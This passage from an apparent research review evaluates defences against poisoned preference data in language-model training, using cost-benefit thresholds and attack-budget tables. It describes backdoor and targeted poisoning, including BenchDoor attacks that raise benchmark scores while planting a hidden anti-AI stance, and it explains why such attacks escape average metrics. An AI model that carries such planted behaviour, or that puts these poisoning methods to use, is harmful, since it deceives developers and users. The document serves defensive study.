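None of the six tested an attacker who knows the defence. Yang and colleagues point out that their guarantees hold even against such an attacker, but these only limit the damage and are too loose to predict how a model will behave. Their targeted attack was designed against plain DPO and wasted 42% of its flips on pairs that Trim-K removed. An attacker who expected Trim-K would avoid those pairs, so Trim-K would probably do worse than its reported 0.335.

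Keeping the defence secret may not help much. Trim-K's ranking depends only on the prompts and responses, so anyone with a copy of the data and a similar embedding network could estimate it. Wu and colleagues also found that, in simulated robot control, attacks designed without knowledge of the reward model's architecture worked about as well as attacks designed with it. Attack success fell fairly slowly as the attacker saw less of the dataset.

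They also found that the most effective attack differs between domains, and sometimes between tasks in the same domain. A defence that stops one targeted attack may fail against another, so the third condition calls for several attacks.

### What each measure hides

A targeted attack can barely change average accuracy, because few test pairs concern the target. Suppose 0.3% of held-out pairs concern one subject, and an attack lowers the model's agreement with annotators on that subject from 70% to 30%. Overall accuracy falls by 0.12 percentage points. A test of 1,000 pairs would include about three on the subject. Wu and colleagues argue that a developer could attribute even a fall of more than 10% to ordinary disagreement among annotators.

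The measured drop in accuracy from using a defence on clean data also depends on the test data. Jian and Yang found that WDPO, one of the worst-case losses, was 2.0 points less accurate than plain DPO on a small Qwen model when the test pairs resembled the training pairs. When they changed the mix of groups, the wording of the prompts and the preferences all at once, WDPO was 1.6 points more accurate. On a LLaMA model, it was less accurate in both tests. A developer whose users differ from the annotators could therefore overestimate how much a defence reduces accuracy.

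Candidate-set KL measures distance from a clean-trained model, not the quality of responses. In Yang and colleagues' candidate lists, 98 of the 100 responses are random draws from the training data, so nearly all of them answer some other prompt. Much of the distance may therefore reflect how the models rank irrelevant text.

Like accuracy, the distance is an average over prompts. If an attack reverses a 95/5 preference between two responses to 5/95, the KL on that prompt is about 2.65. If it does this on 0.3% of prompts, the average rises by only 0.008, less than half of what Trim-K adds on clean data. By this measure, a successful attack on one subject would therefore look less serious than the defence against it.

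Attack success rates measure the attacker's goal directly, but only for the goal and trigger that the researchers chose. Fu and colleagues found that the effect of poisoning can spread to triggers that never appeared in the poisoned data, so testing only the original trigger can understate the model's vulnerability. In most of their experiments, Wu and colleagues deliberately chose hard goals, promoting the outcomes that a clean reward model scored lowest and demoting those it scored highest. An attacker with a more modest aim might succeed with less poisoned data.

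### A better benchmark score from poisoned data

Developers often judge a dataset by whether it raises a model's benchmark score. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied BenchDoor attacks, in which attackers exploit this habit by supplying data that raises the score and also plants a hidden behaviour. Most of their experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. The benchmark score rose in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, and the attacks succeeded 82–100% of the time with 2–10% of the data poisoned.

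They also tested DPO on a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with 10% of the pairs poisoned. The attacker wanted the model to express a negative view of AI whenever a prompt was about AI, even if the user hadn't asked for an opinion. The benchmark score is how often a model's answer beat the dataset's original preferred response on helpfulness.

| Model | Attack success before DPO | Attack success after DPO | Benchmark before DPO | Benchmark after DPO |
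| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1% | 30% | 39.4 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 7% | 58.2 | 76.5 |

A rising score doesn't show that the data is safe. Nor does it show that the poison raised the score, because the comparison is with the model before DPO, and training on clean pairs might have raised it further. In the supervised experiments with an unaltered benchmark, more poison meant a smaller improvement. A developer who trains only on the poisoned version sees an improvement but can't tell whether clean data would have produced a larger one. Each result also comes from a single run.

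The DPO attack looks far stronger when judged only by how the models rank responses. After training, Pythia gave the attacker's response a higher probability than the alternative in 98.7% of the poisoned training pairs, and Qwen did so in 99.6%. Yet Qwen expressed the negative view in only 7% of its answers to new prompts.

General benchmarks are also a poor guide to how strong a defence should be. Jian and Yang trained a three-billion-parameter LLaMA model with TPO, letting its imaginary opponent flip 0%, 1% or 5% of the labels. The model's average scores on six benchmarks were 38.0, 37.8 and 38.2 respectively, which gives a developer almost no basis for choosing between the settings.

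### When a defence is worth its cost

Suppose a defence costs $c$ on clean data and reduces the loss by $g$ if there is an attack, and the probability of an attack is $p$. The expected cost is $(1-p)c$ and the expected benefit is $pg$, so the defence is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

We can estimate both the harm and the benefit of Trim-K from the SHP experiment if we treat candidate-set KL as the loss. Trim-K raises this loss by 0.018 on clean data. Under the top-impact attack, it lowers the loss from 0.155 to 0.018, a reduction of 0.137. The break-even probability of an attack is therefore 0.018/(0.018 + 0.137), or 12%.

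The table repeats this calculation for the defences whose effect on clean data is known at the same strength used under attack. In the last column, drift caused by an attack counts ten times as much as drift on clean data.

| Defence | Clean-data cost | Break-even, top-impact attack | Break-even, random flips | Break-even, targeted attack | Targeted attack, harm counted ten times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
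| Trim-K | 0.018 | 12% | 90% | Never | Never |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.007 | 7% | 64% | Never | Never |
| Regularised DPO | 0.069 | 60% | Never | 30% | 4% |
| Regularised Trim-K | 0.080 | 52% | Never | 32% | 4% |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 64% | Never | 34% | 5% |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 63% | Never | 33% | 5% |

"Never" means the defence left the model further from the clean-trained one than plain DPO did, so no probability of attack would justify it. The 90% figure for Trim-K under random flips is very uncertain because a gain of 0.002 may be noise. The true answer there could easily be "never" too.

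The low thresholds for Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K apply only to an attacker who flips exactly the pairs these defences target, but a developer doesn't know which attack to expect. If a fraction $s$ of attacks are top-impact and the rest are targeted, Trim-K's average gain is $0.137s - 0.046(1-s)$, which is positive only if $s$ is above 25%. With an even split, Trim-K breaks even at a 28% probability of attack.

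Adding trimming to a regularisation penalty improves the result under the targeted attack by another 0.012 but worsens it on clean data by another 0.011. Trimming is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of such an attack is above about 48%.

These thresholds all assume that an attacker flips 30% of the labels. In the smaller experiments with 5% flipped, the regularised methods ended further from the clean-trained model than plain DPO did, so by this measure they would never be worthwhile against an attack of that size.

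### If a successful attack is far worse than lost utility

Candidate-set KL gives a drift of 0.05 the same weight whether it comes from missing data or from an attacker, but most developers would consider the attack worse. If harm under attack counts ten times as much, the threshold for Trim-K against the top-impact attack falls from 12% to 1.3%, and the threshold for regularised DPO against the targeted attack falls from 30% to 4%. With a factor of 100, they fall to about 0.1% and 0.4%. A larger factor can't justify a defence that makes the attack worse, because it multiplies a negative gain.

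Harm may also not grow smoothly with distance. A model that gives dangerous instructions after a secret word has a serious fault even if it is otherwise identical to a clean one. Let $H$ be the harm of a successful attack, in the same units as $c$, and let $d$ be the amount by which the defence lowers the attack's chance of success. Ignoring other effects of the attack, the defence is worthwhile if

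$$p > \frac{c}{c + dH}$$

If $c = 0.018$ and $H = 1$, a successful attack is about 55 times as bad as the utility lost on clean data. The break-even probability is then 3.5% if the defence cuts the attack's chance of success by 50 percentage points, and 26% if it cuts that chance by only five points.

When the possible harm is very large, the case for using a defence depends almost entirely on $d$. The loss filter that Wu and colleagues tested left the attack on their safety reward model almost 100% effective, so its $d$ was close to zero. A developer who is very worried about that attack therefore has little more reason to use the filter than one who isn't worried at all. Nobody has measured $d$ for Trim-K against an attack on a single subject, and we can't infer it from an average distance over all subjects.

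### How common are real attacks?

There appears to be no public estimate of how often anyone poisons preference data, and no well-documented case of an attack on a deployed model's preference data. The probability of attack used in these calculations is therefore a guess.

The available evidence shows only that attacks are possible. *LLM Hypnosis* showed that a single ordinary user can change a model through prompts and votes, but only in an experiment. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) showed that an attacker could, at reasonable cost, corrupt a substantial part of some datasets collected from the web. That study covers web pages and Wikipedia snapshots rather than preference pairs, which developers collect differently. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the practical exploitation of poisoning attacks remained an open research question.

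The lack of known attacks is weak evidence of safety, since a good attack leaves ordinary measures unchanged and developers rarely publish their preference data. Suppose a developer has trained 20 models and never detected an attack. If it would have detected every attack, it can be 95% confident that the attack rate is below about 14% per model. If it would have detected only half of them, the limit rises to 28%, and if it would have detected only one in ten, 20 models are too few to set a useful limit. Even the 14% limit is too high to rule out attack rates of 7% or 12%, the thresholds in the table.

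Past cases may also be a poor guide to future attacks, because attackers have more reason to poison a dataset once many developers use it. But labels from employees are presumably harder to poison than votes from anonymous accounts, so it makes sense for developers to estimate the probability of poisoning, and choose the strength of the defence, separately for each source.

### Guessing the attack budget

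Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K also require a guess at the number of flipped pairs. The guarantee does not hold if the guess is too low, but guessing too high loses more honest data. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong guess on samples of 6,000 pairs from three datasets. In every test, a targeted attack flipped 20% of the labels, while the defender's guess ranged from 0% to 32%. The table shows candidate-set KL over the two responses in each held-out pair, averaged over three runs.

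| Dataset | Method | Assumed 0% | Assumed 4% | Assumed 16% | Assumed 32% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHP | Trim-K | 0.074 | 0.079 | 0.088 | 0.089 |
| SHP | Regularised Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.038 | 0.036 |
| HH-RLHF | Trim-K | 0.082 | 0.083 | 0.098 | 0.110 |
| HH-RLHF | Regularised Trim-K | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | Trim-K | 0.048 | 0.051 | 0.056 | 0.060 |
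| UltraFeedback | Regularised Trim-K | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

At an assumed budget of 0%, Trim-K is plain DPO. Unregularised trimming generally did worse as the assumed budget rose, even when the rise brought it closer to the true budget. The regularised versions beat undefended DPO at every assumed budget on all three datasets. Soft-Trim-K followed the same pattern, both with and without regularisation.

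The regularised methods appear to tolerate a wrong guess about the attack budget because the guess has little effect on them. At an assumed budget of 0%, they remove nothing, and the penalty alone provided 91–96% of the improvement that regularised Trim-K achieved at 32%. The penalty's strength matters more, but this study didn't vary it. The study also didn't vary the size of the real attack, so it doesn't show how much a wrong guess harms a regularised defence when few or no labels are flipped.

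Yang and colleagues also tried to find the best assumed budget for each method, dataset and run. They chose the one that brought the model closest to a clean-trained model on 500 held-out pairs, then tested it on another 1,000. Their choice was the best available on the new pairs in 31 of 36 cases. But it can't be read as an estimate of the share of flipped labels, which was 20% throughout. Without regularisation, the chosen budget was 0%, meaning no trimming, in 16 of 18 cases. With regularisation, it was 32%, the highest value available, in 15 of 18.

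A real developer couldn't use this procedure, because it requires a model trained on honest labels. The closest substitute is to treat the most trusted part of the data as clean, plant attacks in a copy of it, and compare several strengths of the defence in all four conditions. This gives estimates of $c$ and $g$ for the developer's own model and data. Win rate and attack success would be better measures for this than candidate-set KL.

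A rehearsal takes a lot of computation, since testing five defence strengths in four conditions requires 20 training runs before any repeats. Using a smaller model would reduce the computation but might give the wrong answer, because Fu and colleagues found that the effect of model size on resilience to poisoning varies between model families.
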